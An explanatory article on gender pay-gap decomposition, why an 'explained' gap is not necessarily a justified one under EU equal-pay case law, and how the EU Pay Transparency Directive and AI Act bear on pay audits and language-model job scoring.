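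The European Union directive recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin. But according to the text published by the Council of the EU, this does not require employers to collect data on any ground other than sex. An employer can therefore report its pay gap in every category as the directive requires without finding out whether it underpays minority women.

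## When an explained gap is treated as a justified one

In ordinary English, to explain something can also mean to excuse it. People who write about pay often confuse the two meanings and treat the explained part of a gap as fair.

The jobs website Glassdoor (2016) divided the US gender pay gap into 67% "due to worker differences" and an unexplained 33% that it labelled "possible workplace gender bias". The unexplained part was below half in all five countries it listed, although it reached 49% in Germany. Glassdoor took this to suggest that overt discrimination alone does not explain most of the gap. That claim is defensible because it is limited to overt discrimination, but the labels exclude the possibility that bias contributed to the worker differences, which included occupation.

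Blau and Kahn found in *The Gender Wage Gap* that by 2010 conventional measures of human capital, such as education and experience, explained little of the US gender pay gap, while occupation and industry remained important. Much of the explained part therefore comes from differences in the work women and men do.

### From "explained" to "fair"

Written out in full, the argument that an explained gap is a fair one goes like this:

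1. A model attributes the gap to some variable, such as performance ratings.
2. That variable is a legitimate basis for pay.
3. Managers measured and awarded it without bias.
4. The extra pay attached to it is in proportion to its value to the employer.
5. Therefore, the gap is fair.

Suppose a company pays everyone 50,000 plus 5,000 for each point of their performance rating. Men average 3.5 points and women 3.1, so men average 67,500 and women 65,500. The raw gap is 2,000, and it disappears when a regression holds ratings constant. The payroll data fully support the claim that ratings account for the gap. (Real data give weaker support, because the explained share also depends on the reference group and on whether comparable men exist.)

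The data can't establish that performance is a legitimate basis for pay, though few people would dispute that it is. For a more doubtful criterion, such as Duke Power's diploma rule, an employer could check whether people who meet it do the job better. This requires a measure of job performance that doesn't depend on the criterion.

The payroll data also don't show whether the ratings were fair. If managers give women 0.4 points less than men for the same work, the entire 2,000 is discrimination, but if the men did better work, none of it is. The regression gives the same result in both cases, as it did in the company that refused to promote qualified women. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to study the ratings, for example by asking a second assessor to rate the same work without knowing who did it.

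People who make the argument often leave out the condition about proportion. The regression estimates the value of a rating point from what the company already pays. If the company doubled the reward to 10,000 a point, the raw gap would double to 4,000 and ratings would still explain all of it.

### What the European Court of Justice requires

Under EU equal-pay law, once there is evidence of discrimination, the employer has to prove that objective factors unrelated to sex justify its practice. Four cases show how far this test differs from a statistical explanation.

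The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid the same basic wage to everyone in a pay grade, then added individual supplements, mainly for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew only their total pay, so a woman who earned less than a male colleague couldn't find out why. Their union sued on behalf of two women, one in the laboratory and one in the warehouse, and lost because its figures covered too few people. It sued again with pay data for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, which showed that the men averaged 6.85% more than the women.

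The European Court of Justice decided the case in 1989 as *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark / Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening*, usually known as *Danfoss*. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, women need only show that their average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that it doesn't discriminate.

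The Court then examined each supplement separately. The employers' side said "flexibility" meant the overall quality of a person's work, including enthusiasm and initiative. The Court accepted that this criterion is neutral in itself, but held that if it systematically left women with less pay, the employer must have misapplied it, since it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. Quality of work therefore couldn't justify the difference. In a regression that controlled for quality scores, the same pattern would count as an explanation, and the adjusted gap would be smaller.

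The Court's inference is more convincing for a large workforce than for a small team, where the women might by chance include several weak performers. Even a large employer might have hired men and women with different levels of experience, but it would then have to give experience as the reason for the gap, and a court could examine that.

The Court was more lenient about the other criteria. It recognised that women with family duties may find it harder to work variable hours or in different places, and that women may have had fewer chances to train. An employer could still reward adaptability or training by showing that it mattered for the employee's specific tasks, and could reward seniority without special justification.

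A British case tested that exception 17 years later. Mrs Cadman, an inspector in a managerial post at the Health and Safety Executive, earned £35,129 a year. Four male inspectors in her pay band earned between £39,125 and £44,183, and she earned 17% less than their average. All four had longer service, some of it in more junior posts. Women in that part of the workforce had shorter service than men on average.

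In *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that employers may generally reward length of service without proving its importance for each job, because service usually brings experience, and experience usually helps people work better. If a worker produces evidence that raises serious doubts about this for a particular job, the employer has to prove that it is true for that job.

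For seniority, then, explaining a gap comes close to justifying it. But the Court didn't find that women had an equal chance to accumulate service. In *Danfoss* it had acknowledged that women might have entered the labour market more recently and might interrupt their careers more often. A legally justified gap can therefore still result from unequal opportunities and may not be entirely fair.

### A cause is not always a justification

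In 1986 Pamela Enderby, a speech therapist in Britain's National Health Service, complained that she earned £10,106 a year, while a clinical psychologist at an equivalent level earned £12,527 and a pharmacist £14,106. Almost all speech therapists were women, and most pharmacists were men. An industrial tribunal attributed the differences to separate collective bargaining for each profession, which it found was not discriminatory. On appeal, another tribunal held that the job market had contributed to the pharmacists' higher pay, and that this was enough to justify the whole difference.

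A pay model that controlled for profession would have shown no gap between speech therapists and pharmacists. But in *Dr. Pamela Mary Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the European Court of Justice assumed that the jobs were of equal value and held that negotiating their pay separately was not enough to justify the difference. Otherwise an employer could easily avoid paying women equally by bargaining separately with each profession. XpertHR's *Defences narrowed* concludes from the case that an employer needs an objective justification for a pay difference as well as a non-discriminatory reason.

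A shortage of pharmacists could justify paying them more, but if a national court can work out how much of the pay difference the shortage caused, the shortage justifies only that much. If it caused £1,000 of the £4,000 difference between Enderby and the pharmacist, the employer would still have to justify the other £3,000. The Court's method resembles a decomposition because it divides a difference into parts, but the Court also asks whether each cause is a good reason for paying someone more. According to the European Commission's *Equal Pay* (2019), a later Irish case, *Kenny*, requires a justification to correspond to a real need of the employer.

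The reason must also have existed when the employer set the pay. In the European Court of Justice's *Susanna Brunnhofer v Bank der österreichischen Postsparkasse AG* (2001), a bank had given a newly hired man a larger monthly supplement than a woman in the same job category. The bank said he was more able and had more responsibility. According to *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG*, a summary by the law firm Thompsons, the Court replied that nobody can judge performance objectively before a person starts work. If an auditor loaded the payroll a few years later and the man had excellent ratings by then, a model could attribute his supplement to them, even though they didn't exist when the bank set it.

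*Brunnhofer* also limits what claimants can infer from statistics. Thompsons notes that being in the same job category under a collective agreement did not prove that the two employees did equal work. The national court had to examine what they actually did. An adjusted gap within a category is therefore not conclusive evidence for the claimant, nor is the lack of one conclusive for the employer.

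### The man who asked for more

In 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on a pay gap whose explanation many managers would consider perfectly fair. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Equal Pay*, an employer offered a man and a woman the same base salary. The man asked for more and got it. The woman, who joined shortly afterwards, asked for extra unpaid leave instead and got that. Her commission plan was also better than his.

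The woman sued for the man's base salary and won. The law firm Heuking (2023) reports that her lower pay for the same work created a presumption of sex discrimination, which his allegedly better negotiating skills could not rebut. The court also rejected the employer's argument that the man had replaced a better-paid woman.

If the payroll file had recorded who asked for more money, a model could have explained the whole difference in base pay. But success in negotiation may depend on gender. The German Women Lawyers' Association (djb) argues that women often underestimate the value of their skills, and that employers may be less willing to meet women's demands because they expect them to take career breaks. Negotiation would then be a tainted control, because adjusting for it could hide discrimination.

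The employer could fairly say that each candidate received what they had asked for, and that the woman may have preferred the leave. But the European Commission explains that under EU case law, equality applies to each element of pay separately, so a better commission plan doesn't compensate for a lower base salary. An audit of total pay could therefore find no gap in a company where a woman has a valid claim about her base pay.

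German law has since moved further from company averages. In *Anspruch auf Entgeltdifferenz wegen Geschlechtsdiskriminierung* (2025), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered the case of a woman who had used her employer's intranet pay dashboard to compare her pay with that of particular men, who earned more than the median man at their level. The employer said that the men did different work and that she earned less than even the median woman because she performed poorly.

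A lower court had held that one better-paid man was not enough to suggest discrimination, given the number of men and the median pay of each sex. The Federal Labour Court disagreed, ruling that if a woman proves that one man earns more for the same or equivalent work, the law presumes discrimination, whatever the medians. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the employer had rebutted the presumption.

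A rule that compares a woman's pay with that of one higher-paid man would be a terrible statistical test. In a category of ten men and ten women whose pay has nothing to do with gender, about 91% of the women would, on average, earn less than at least one of the men, and the same would be true of the men compared with the women. The rule makes sense only because it opens an inquiry in which the employer can respond. But an employer in Germany can't prevent that inquiry by pointing to an adjusted gap of zero.

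### Whether an explanation changes people's minds

Most pay gaps never reach a court, so it matters how employees, managers and voters respond to the figures. The most direct experiment would show all participants the same gap but tell only half of them that a model had explained it. The closest studies instead vary the size of the gap or the kind of figure shown.

In *How Do Beliefs About the Gender Wage Gap Affect the Demand for Public Policy?*, Settele (2022) gave Americans one of two truthful estimates, 74% or 94%, of what women earn relative to men with the same characteristics. According to *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023), people stated their beliefs about the gap before and after seeing the figure, then gave their views on six policies for gender equality.

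Believing that the gap was larger increased support for equal-pay laws and affirmative action. Settele attributes the change mainly to beliefs about discrimination and concern for fairness, and less to self-interest. Doubts about the effectiveness of government action limited the increase, and beliefs about the gap did not explain the divide between political parties.

If employees respond the same way, a company that shows them only its adjusted gap will face less pressure to act than one that shows them the raw gap. But Settele's two figures were for the whole country and were 20 percentage points apart. A company's raw and adjusted gaps usually differ by less, and its employees know something about how it treats people.

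An adjusted gap may also provoke more anger than a raw gap of the same size, because it compares people who are more alike. In *Informing about Gender Inequality*, Brüggemann, Adriaans and colleagues (2025) designed a cross-national experiment around this idea and predicted that information about an adjusted gap would increase support for equality policies more than information about an unadjusted one. Their conference abstract gives no results. Even if they are right, adjustment usually makes the gap much smaller, which could outweigh the effect.

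People also disagree about whether performance is a fair reason for a gap to persist. In an experiment described in *Color, Gender, and Bias* (2025), participants divided a pay budget between closing a gender gap and rewarding performance. One put 10,000 towards performance "because it is equal and fair", and another put 10,000 towards reducing inequity and also called that fair. The first participant assumed that the performance measure was fair. These two comments don't show how common either view is.

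Workers who are paid less may still mind the gap after their employer tells them a model has explained it, even if the explanation is good. In *The Effect of Unfair Chances and Gender Discrimination on Labor Supply*, Gagnon, Bosmans and Riedl (2020) randomly assigned workers on an online platform to different piece rates and different chances of getting the higher one. Unequal pay made low-wage workers do less work, whether the chances had been fair or unfair.

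### Companies that report almost no gap

Disney's adjusted pay ratios for 2025 are close to parity, although its unadjusted ones are well below it. The adjusted ratios help show whether Disney pays people equally within the same role, but they could be just as close to parity if it had filled the better-paid roles unfairly. The unadjusted ratios don't show whether it did either, since they also reflect who applied and what experience they had.

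Citigroup reported an even larger contrast in January 2019. Its female employees worldwide earned 99% as much as men after adjustment for factors such as job function, level and country, but without adjustment the median woman earned 71% as much as the median man. The bank said it needed more women in senior and higher-paid roles, and set a goal of at least 40% women in jobs from assistant vice-president to managing director by the end of 2021. This was better than presenting the explained gap as a clean result, because the bank treated the distribution of jobs as something it could change.

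Mastercard limits its dollar-for-dollar claim to people in comparable jobs. Without that condition, a reader could think women and men at Mastercard earn the same on average. The figure is evidence that the company maintains equal pay within jobs, which takes some effort in a large organisation.

### Judges, compliance procedures and audit-washing

A company that audits its pay every year can also cite the audit itself as a sign of good faith. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that US employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, she argued, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

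In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned a company's procedures, those who treated them as relevant to the case, and those who deferred to them. A judge who deferred inferred from the existence of a procedure that the employer hadn't discriminated, without examining whether the procedure worked. Deference became more common over the period.

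The sample ends before pay-equity software became common, so it doesn't show that judges defer to adjusted pay gaps. Disney and Google both reviewed their own pay but still faced class actions, which they paid large sums to settle. The European cases are also evidence against such deference, since they require the employer to prove its justification. Court records can't show how many employees, or their lawyers, decided not to sue after seeing a favourable audit.

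Procedures may also do some good. *In Betrieben mit Gleichstellungsmaßnahmen ist der Gender Pay Gap kleiner* (2023), from the German employment research institute IAB, reports that each additional equality measure in a workplace is associated with a gender pay gap about 2.5 percentage points smaller among full-time employees. The measures might have narrowed the gaps, or employers that already treated women well might have adopted more of them. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that such measures are always purely symbolic.

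In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, can give false assurance that a system complies with the law or with ethical norms. A pay audit can do this even if every calculation is correct, for example when a company uses an adjusted pay ratio of 100% to answer a complaint about promotion.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The auditor may state the limits of the analysis carefully, and the company's press office may then leave them out. An auditor can make that harder by putting the controls in the same sentence as the result, as Mastercard does.

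### In defence of adjusted gaps

Defenders of decomposition say that the explained part shows an employer where to act. If job level accounts for most of the gap, the employer should look at hiring and promotion. If working hours do, it should look at who can get full-time work. At Disney, raising women's pay until the adjusted gap disappeared would barely reduce the much larger unadjusted gap, so closing that gap would require addressing differences in roles and experience.

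This is a good argument for doing the analysis and using the explained part of the gap as a list of things to investigate. But the list is only a rough guide, because the amount each item explains depends on whose pay scale the analyst uses. Even an exact figure for job level would not show whether the cause was biased promotion, biased hiring or a shortage of qualified applicants, so the employer also has to follow up.

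Employers also point out, correctly, that an unexplained gap doesn't prove discrimination. In the Swiss private sector, Strittmatter and Wunsch found an unexplained gap of 13.4% when they matched women and men on only a few characteristics and 4.2% when they matched on every recorded characteristic. The raw gap among the people compared changed relatively little, so the fall came largely from the stricter matching. Calling the full 13.4% discrimination would have ignored many differences between the women and the men. But the result doesn't show that the nine-point reduction represents fair pay differences, because some of the added characteristics, such as occupation, could themselves reflect discrimination.

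Experiments can provide the causal evidence that payroll data lack. Fortune (2016) describes one in which Emilio Castilla, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, asked managers to allocate bonuses using fictional employee profiles. The women received smaller bonuses than men with the same backgrounds and performance, although the managers were told to consider only merit. Since only the employee's gender differed, poor performance or a wish for flexible hours couldn't explain the result. The experiment shows that such bias can occur, but not how much of any employer's pay gap it causes.

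In a European court, lack of proof helps an employer less than it would in a scientific debate. The women at Danfoss only had to show enough to make the employer account for the 6.85% difference, without proving that discrimination caused it.

Publishing both figures seems better than publishing either alone. A reader who sees 99% and 71% together can tell that women at Citigroup are concentrated in lower-paid jobs, which neither number shows by itself. *Gender Inequality over the Life Cycle, Information Provision and Policy Preferences* (2024), an experiment with four thousand Germans, provides some indirect support. Learning about both the gender gap in earnings and the gap in pensions changed people's views on how important it is to reduce inequality, while learning about only one mostly did not. The support is indirect because earnings and pension gaps are two separate disadvantages,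 whereas an adjusted pay gap may seem to cancel the raw one.

That is a real risk when a company tells readers which figure to believe, as Disney does by calling its adjusted ratios "more meaningful". The company could instead publish the figures that the adjusted gap leaves out, including how many women and men at each job level were eligible for promotion, how many applied and how many succeeded, and the starting levels of new employees with similar experience. Managers' opinions might still influence who counted as eligible, but readers could see whether women were missing from the applicants or from the people promoted.

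## Pay-gap models under the EU Pay Transparency Directive

Disney and Citigroup could choose which pay figures to publish and how to describe them. Larger employers will have much less choice under the European Union's pay transparency directive (Directive 2023/970), which specifies which gaps they must report and how they must respond to large ones. An employer can meet all of these duties with simple averages and written reasons, but statistical and AI models can be used at several points.

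A directive sets minimum rules that each member state has to write into its own law. The deadline for this one was 7 June 2026, and most states missed it. This section explains the procedure using an imaginary company that applies the directive as written.

The company has 300 employees, including 50 technicians and 50 customer advisers. Men hold 40 of the technician jobs, and women hold 40 of the adviser jobs. Technicians earn an average of 40,000 a year and advisers 36,000. Within each job, women and men earn the same on average.

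### Valuing the jobs

The right to equal pay covers work of equal value as well as identical work, so an employer has to decide whether, for example, a technician's job is worth more than an adviser's. Article 4 requires the employer to compare jobs by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, plus any other factor relevant to the job. The employer gives each factor a weight.

The European Commission and the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) issued guidelines for this on 26 March 2026. The guidelines are voluntary and divide the four factors into subfactors, each with levels from 0 to 5 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Effort, for instance, includes mental, emotional and physical demands. Employers with more than 250 workers score every job on the subfactors, apply their own weights and group jobs with similar totals into pay grades.

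With a single score for each factor, the imaginary company's evaluation might look like this:

| Factor | Weight | Technician | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 40% | 3 | 4 |
| Responsibility | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Effort | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Working conditions | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 3.1 | 3.3 |

If one grade runs from 3.0 to 3.5, the two jobs have equal value. But the advisers' score for effort reflects the strain of dealing with angry customers all day. If a committee overlooked that strain and gave them a 1 for effort, their total would fall to 2.9, which would put them in a lower grade.

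Lewis Silkin warns that employers that choose their own subfactors may leave out psychosocial skills, which are more common in female-dominated roles, and that those that set their own weights may give too much weight to physical strength. The directive requires that "relevant soft skills shall not be undervalued".

The main safeguard is that the employer must agree the criteria with workers' representatives, but a company without any can choose the criteria alone. Agreement on the criteria also doesn't guarantee good scores. Both sides could agree that effort includes emotional strain and still underestimate how much an adviser's job involves.

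### Letting a model score the jobs

Job evaluation is slow, so employers may be tempted to automate it. The EIGE toolkit recommends that small and medium-sized employers compare every job directly with every other. A company with 30 different jobs would need 435 comparisons, which a language model could finish in minutes. A model could also draft job profiles from the questionnaires and interviews that the toolkit recommends, or find gendered job titles such as "waitress".

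Using a model to find gendered job titles is low-risk because anyone can check the result. A model's score for the effort a job requires is much harder to check, because no database records a job's true value. These scores are usually compared with a committee's judgement, and the committee may share the model's bias.

Statistical models were a risk here well before language models. An employer can fit its weights to current pay, so that the evaluation reproduces the existing pay order as closely as possible. In the imaginary company, advisers score one point higher on skills and technicians score two points higher on working conditions. Technicians rank higher overall only if the weight on working conditions is more than half the weight on skills. Fitting to current pay would produce such weights because technicians earn more. If the company has been undervaluing the advisers' work, that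 undervaluation will then look like an objective result.

A language model may do something similar without access to the payroll. Its training text includes job advertisements and salary discussions, so it may associate some jobs with low pay and give them lower scores. The EIGE guidelines tell evaluators to rely on the job profile and ignore the person in the job and their current pay. Leaving the salary out of the prompt doesn't remove what the model has learned about how much such jobs usually pay.

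An employer can test for part of this problem by submitting the advisers' profile under different titles, such as "customer adviser" and "technical support engineer", without changing the duties. If the score rises with the second title, the model is responding to something other than the work. Repeating the identical prompt would show how much the score varies when nothing changes. But a model could pass both tests and still undervalue emotional effort in every job.

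It is safer to have the committee and the model score the jobs independently, then examine where the scores differ. A difference might reveal a job demand that either the committee or the model missed. The employer still needs a reason for each final score that it can defend to workers' representatives. A language model's explanation of its score is a poor substitute, because it may not describe how the model produced the score.

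### Drawing the categories

The company now groups its workers into categories of people who do the same work or work of equal value. Technicians and advisers belong in one category if the company accepts the scores in the table. The 50 men in that category earn 39,200 on average, because most of them are technicians. The 50 women earn 36,800 on average, so the gap is 6.1%.

If the committee had given the advisers a 1 for effort, technicians and advisers would be in separate categories. Women and men earn the same within each job, so both categories would have a gap of zero, without anyone changing pay or running a regression.

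Sorting workers into categories therefore works like a control variable, because comparing women and men only within a category holds the value of their jobs constant, much as exact matching on that value would. The 6.1% is still a raw gap, because the company has not adjusted it for anything within the category, but the company already made its most important choice of control when it sorted workers into categories.

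The directive requires employers to group workers into categories in a "non-arbitrary" way, based on the agreed criteria. Employers need the cooperation of workers' representatives in this grouping only where national law or practice provides for it. The representatives therefore have a stronger right to a say in the criteria than in the categories, even though an employer can change a measured gap by moving one job to another category.

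Even well-drawn categories can't reveal every kind of discrimination. Senior and junior jobs belong in separate categories because they differ in value, so the company that refused to promote 20 qualified women would report no pay gap in either one.

### Reporting the gaps

Article 9 requires seven kinds of figure:

- the average gender pay gap across the whole workforce
- the same gap for variable pay, such as bonuses
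- the median gap
- the median gap for variable pay
- the proportions of women and men who receive variable pay
- the proportions of women and men in each quarter of the pay distribution
- the gap in each category of workers, with basic and variable pay shown separately

None of these figures requires a regression, and they show some of what comparisons within categories miss. If an employer keeps women out of senior jobs, it will probably have a pay gap across its whole workforce and few women in the top pay quarter. But neither figure can trigger a joint pay assessment, which depends only on the gaps within categories.

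The authorities publish the first six figures in a form that lets people compare employers. The category gaps go to the employer's workers and their representatives and, on request, to labour inspectors and equality bodies. Mastercard does almost the opposite, leading with a comparison of people in the same job family and career level. An employer may still publish an explanation alongside its figures, and could include an adjusted gap in it.

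The gaps are unadjusted, except that using hourly pay controls for working time. The directive defines a worker's pay level as gross annual pay and the corresponding gross hourly pay. A woman who earns 32,000 for an 80% job has the same hourly pay as a full-time man on 40,000 but 20% less annual pay. Controlling for working time makes a large difference where many women work part-time.

The adopted text sets the reporting deadlines in years after the directive takes effect, and Jones Day's *EU pay transparency what employers need to know* (2025) gives them as calendar dates:

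| Number of workers | First report due by | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 7 June 2027 | every year |
| 150–249 | 7 June 2027 | every three years |
| 100–149 | 7 June 2031 | every three years |
| Under 100 | no EU duty | national law may require them |

Each report covers the previous calendar year, so the first ones will describe pay in 2026. The threshold for a joint pay assessment under Article 10 is a gap of at least 5%, although the European Parliament's summary, *Equal pay for equal work between men and women* (2023), gives it as "more than 5%". The mistake is easy to make because Article 24, which lets authorities exclude employers from public contracts, does apply to unjustified gaps of more than 5%.

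Employers with fewer than 100 workers still need to group them into categories of equal work or work of equal value, because Article 7 lets any worker ask for their own pay level and the average pay of women and men in their category. The employer has two months to answer. If the answer could reveal an identifiable colleague's pay, national law may allow only workers' representatives, labour inspectors and equality bodies to see it. They can then advise the worker without disclosing the figures.

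### Justifying a gap of 5% or more

The imaginary company reports its 6.1% gap on 7 June 2027. Small categories will often produce gaps of this size by chance, but this one arises because the company pays advisers less than technicians. The company now has to show that objective, gender-neutral criteria justify the difference. It can use regression to measure how much of the gap each criterion accounts for.

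The company pays everyone an extra 400 for each year of service, and technicians average five more years of service than advisers. Service accounts for 2,000 of the 4,000 difference between the two jobs, and half of the gap between women and men. The adjusted gap is about 3.1%.

Adding job title to the regression would reduce the adjusted gap to zero, because women and men in the same job earn the same. But the company has decided that the two jobs are of equal value, and controlling for title would reverse that decision. Commercial pay-equity software often controls for job title or job family by default, so an employer could do this without noticing. As in *Enderby*, the company would need an objective reason for paying the two jobs differently, such as a shortage of technicians.

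A regression that explains a pay gap may not end the procedure. Article 10 requires a joint pay assessment if the employer "has not justified such a difference", but doesn't specify who judges the justification. Recital 43, an introductory paragraph of the directive, goes further and calls for an assessment if the employer and the workers' representatives do not agree that a gap of at least 5% can be justified. Recitals help courts to interpret a directive but are not binding. If recital 43 prevails, an employer can't avoid an assessment by producing a regression that its workers' representatives reject.

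It is also unclear how Article 10 treats partial justifications. The company has a gap above 5% but can justify half of it. It could argue that the unjustified half, at 3.1%, is below the threshold. The workers' representatives could reply that the threshold applies to the reported gap and that the company hasn't justified all of it. Both arguments are consistent with Article 10, though the second seems closer to its wording.

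Even if the company wins that argument, it can't simply keep the 3.1% gap. Article 9 requires employers to remedy any pay difference between women and men, however small, that objective, gender-neutral criteria don't justify. The 5% threshold only determines when a joint pay assessment becomes compulsory, but a dashboard that shows every category under 5% in green could easily give the impression that smaller unjustified gaps are allowed.

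The company has six months from its report, until 7 December 2027, to remedy the unjustified difference and avoid an assessment. Raising every adviser's pay by 2,000 would cost 100,000 a year and leave only the part of the gap due to service. Raising it by 730 would cost 36,500 and reduce the reported gap to just under 5%. Software that looks for the cheapest way to get below the threshold would recommend the smaller raise, which leaves most of the unjustified difference in place. It might also suggest raising only the women's pay, but that would leave ten male advisers earning less than women in the same job.

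### What workers' representatives can check

Management must consult workers' representatives and then confirm that the reported information is accurate. Article 9 also gives the representatives access to the "methodologies applied by the employer", which should include how the company valued jobs, grouped workers into categories and calculated hourly pay for the reported figures.

It is less clear whether this right covers the regression. Article 9 concerns the report, and the company might not run its regression until afterwards. But workers and their representatives can ask the employer to explain any gap, and the employer must give a "substantiated reply". A reply that states an adjusted gap without listing the controls would hardly be substantiated. To judge the result, representatives would need to know who was in the sample, which variables the model controlled for, which group's pay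 scale it used as the reference, and whether the company tried other versions of the model.

A software vendor may regard some of this as confidential, and the directive has no special rule for commercial models. An employer would be wise to settle this in the purchase contract, because it must answer for the figures whether or not it understands how the software produced them.

Article 12 also prohibits using personal data processed for pay reports, information requests or joint assessments for any purpose other than equal pay. On a plain reading, a vendor could not use those records to train a product that predicts which employees will resign.

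### The joint pay assessment

If the company neither justifies nor fixes the gap in time, it must examine its pay together with workers' representatives. Workers who have no representatives must choose some for this purpose.

The assessment covers the proportions of women and men in each category, their average pay and any gap between them. It also covers how many people had their pay improved after returning from maternity, paternity, parental or carers' leave, if their category received an improvement while they were away. A payroll regression can easily miss this, since someone who was on leave when colleagues got a raise may look like any other lower-paid employee.

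The employer and the workers' representatives jointly establish the reasons for each gap. The employer can present its regression as evidence, but the representatives can dispute the choice of controls or present their own analysis. The two sides then propose measures to remove any unjustified difference. If the employer has done an earlier assessment, they must also evaluate whether the measures from it worked. The employer gives the assessment to its workers and to the national monitoring body.

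When the company carries out the measures, it must review its job evaluation system, or create one if it has none. This could correct a tainted control, but the review begins only if a gap of 5% appears under the existing system. Had the committee overlooked the advisers' emotional effort, both categories would have shown a gap of zero and nobody would have had to review the scores. The advisers' best remedy would then be to bring their own challenge to the valuation of their jobs.

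### If an adviser goes to court

An adviser can bring an equal-pay claim whatever the company has reported. Article 18 keeps the existing rule that once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. If the employer has failed to carry out its transparency duties, it has to disprove discrimination even if she hasn't established those facts, unless it proves that the failure was obviously unintentional and minor.

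The burden of proof changes what a model has to achieve. If the adviser relies on a statistical gap, she wants it to be large and unlikely to arise by chance. But a statistically insignificant gap is weak evidence in the employer's favour when it has to prove that it did not discriminate, particularly in a small category.

If no man does comparable work, Article 19 lets the adviser use statistics or show how the employer would have treated a man in her position. A decomposition on the men's pay scale could help show this, but it needs comparable men, who may be scarce in the segregated workplaces where she would need it.

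Courts must also be able to order the employer to disclose relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information. That evidence could include abandoned versions of a regression, which may show that the employer found a larger gap before choosing the version it published. It might not include a vendor's source code if the employer has no access to it.

A successful claimant is entitled to full compensation, including back pay, with no upper limit. If she loses but had reasonable grounds to sue, the court can consider whether to spare her the costs of the case.

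### How the AI Act treats these tools

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes several uses of AI in employment. An ordinary pay regression may not count as an AI system, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude well-established methods such as linear regression from the definition. A language model that scores jobs clearly meets the definition, and a pay model built on a neural network probably does too.

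The high-risk list covers AI for decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, and AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. A tool that only measures last year's pay gaps makes no such decisions, so it arguably isn't on the list. One that also recommends raises for particular people is much more likely to be on it. Job evaluation tools are harder to classify because they rate jobs instead of people, but their scores can determine the pay range of everyone who does the job.

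Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list. One exemption covers AI that detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns, provided it does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern. An audit of salaries that managers have already set fits this description well. An AI system that scores jobs does not, because it produces new assessments.

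The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work or economic situation. A table of average gaps by category probably isn't profiling, but a list of named employees with the salary each "should" earn may well be. A vendor whose product generates both would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption. Any vendor that does rely on it has to document why its system is not high-risk.

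The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk employment systems to 2 December 2027. Large employers will therefore file their first pay reports almost six months before those duties apply.

The amendment also changed the rules on using sensitive data to find bias. EU data protection law gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not to a person's sex. A gender pay audit therefore doesn't need the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data, but an audit of whether an employer underpays women from ethnic minorities needs a legal basis for using data on ethnic origin.

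The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions such as secure storage and later deletion. The amendment extended this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The permission is for correcting bias in an AI system. An employer that meets the conditions could therefore rely on it to test whether a job-scoring model undervalues work done mostly by minority women, but it would not obviously help an employer audit salaries set by its managers.

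### National law in December 2026

Few countries were ready when the deadline passed in June 2026. *Gender Pay Transparency Directive* (Davies, 2026) counted five member states with final legislation in late July. The number was still five on 18 September, when Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) listed Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia as the only states that had fully implemented the directive. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had partly implemented it, and thirteen others, including France and Spain, were preparing bills or had sent them to parliament.

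Spain has since issued Royal Decree-Law 39/2026, which is intended to implement the directive and took effect on 19 November, according to Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026). The Spanish constitution lets the government legislate by decree in urgent cases, but the lower house of parliament must approve the decree within 30 days for it to remain in force.

Germany was among six countries that had not published a bill by mid-September. DW reports that the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had presented a separate reform of anti-discrimination law that would give people four months instead of two to assert a claim. That reform apparently did not satisfy the Commission. German workers can already rely on the Federal Labour Court's ruling that one better-paid man doing equal work is enough for a presumption of discrimination.

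Croatia, another of the six, published a draft on 2 November, and the public consultation closed on 2 December. According to Deloitte's *EU pay transparency directive*, the draft requires twelve figures instead of seven. Employers with 50 or more workers would also have to publish their conditions for promotion and pay increases. The reports are to go through a national system that Croatia has not yet built.

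Reporting dates may also differ between countries. The Dutch bill, which the government submitted in May 2026, sets the first deadline for employers with 150 or more workers at 7 June 2028, a year after the directive's deadline. A company with offices in several countries will need to check each national law before relying on the EU timetable.

The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private employer until national law implements it. They can still claim equal pay, which the EU treaties and older national laws already guarantee. But a woman whose country hasn't implemented the directive may have no right to see average pay for her category of worker, and may therefore never learn that she has a claim.

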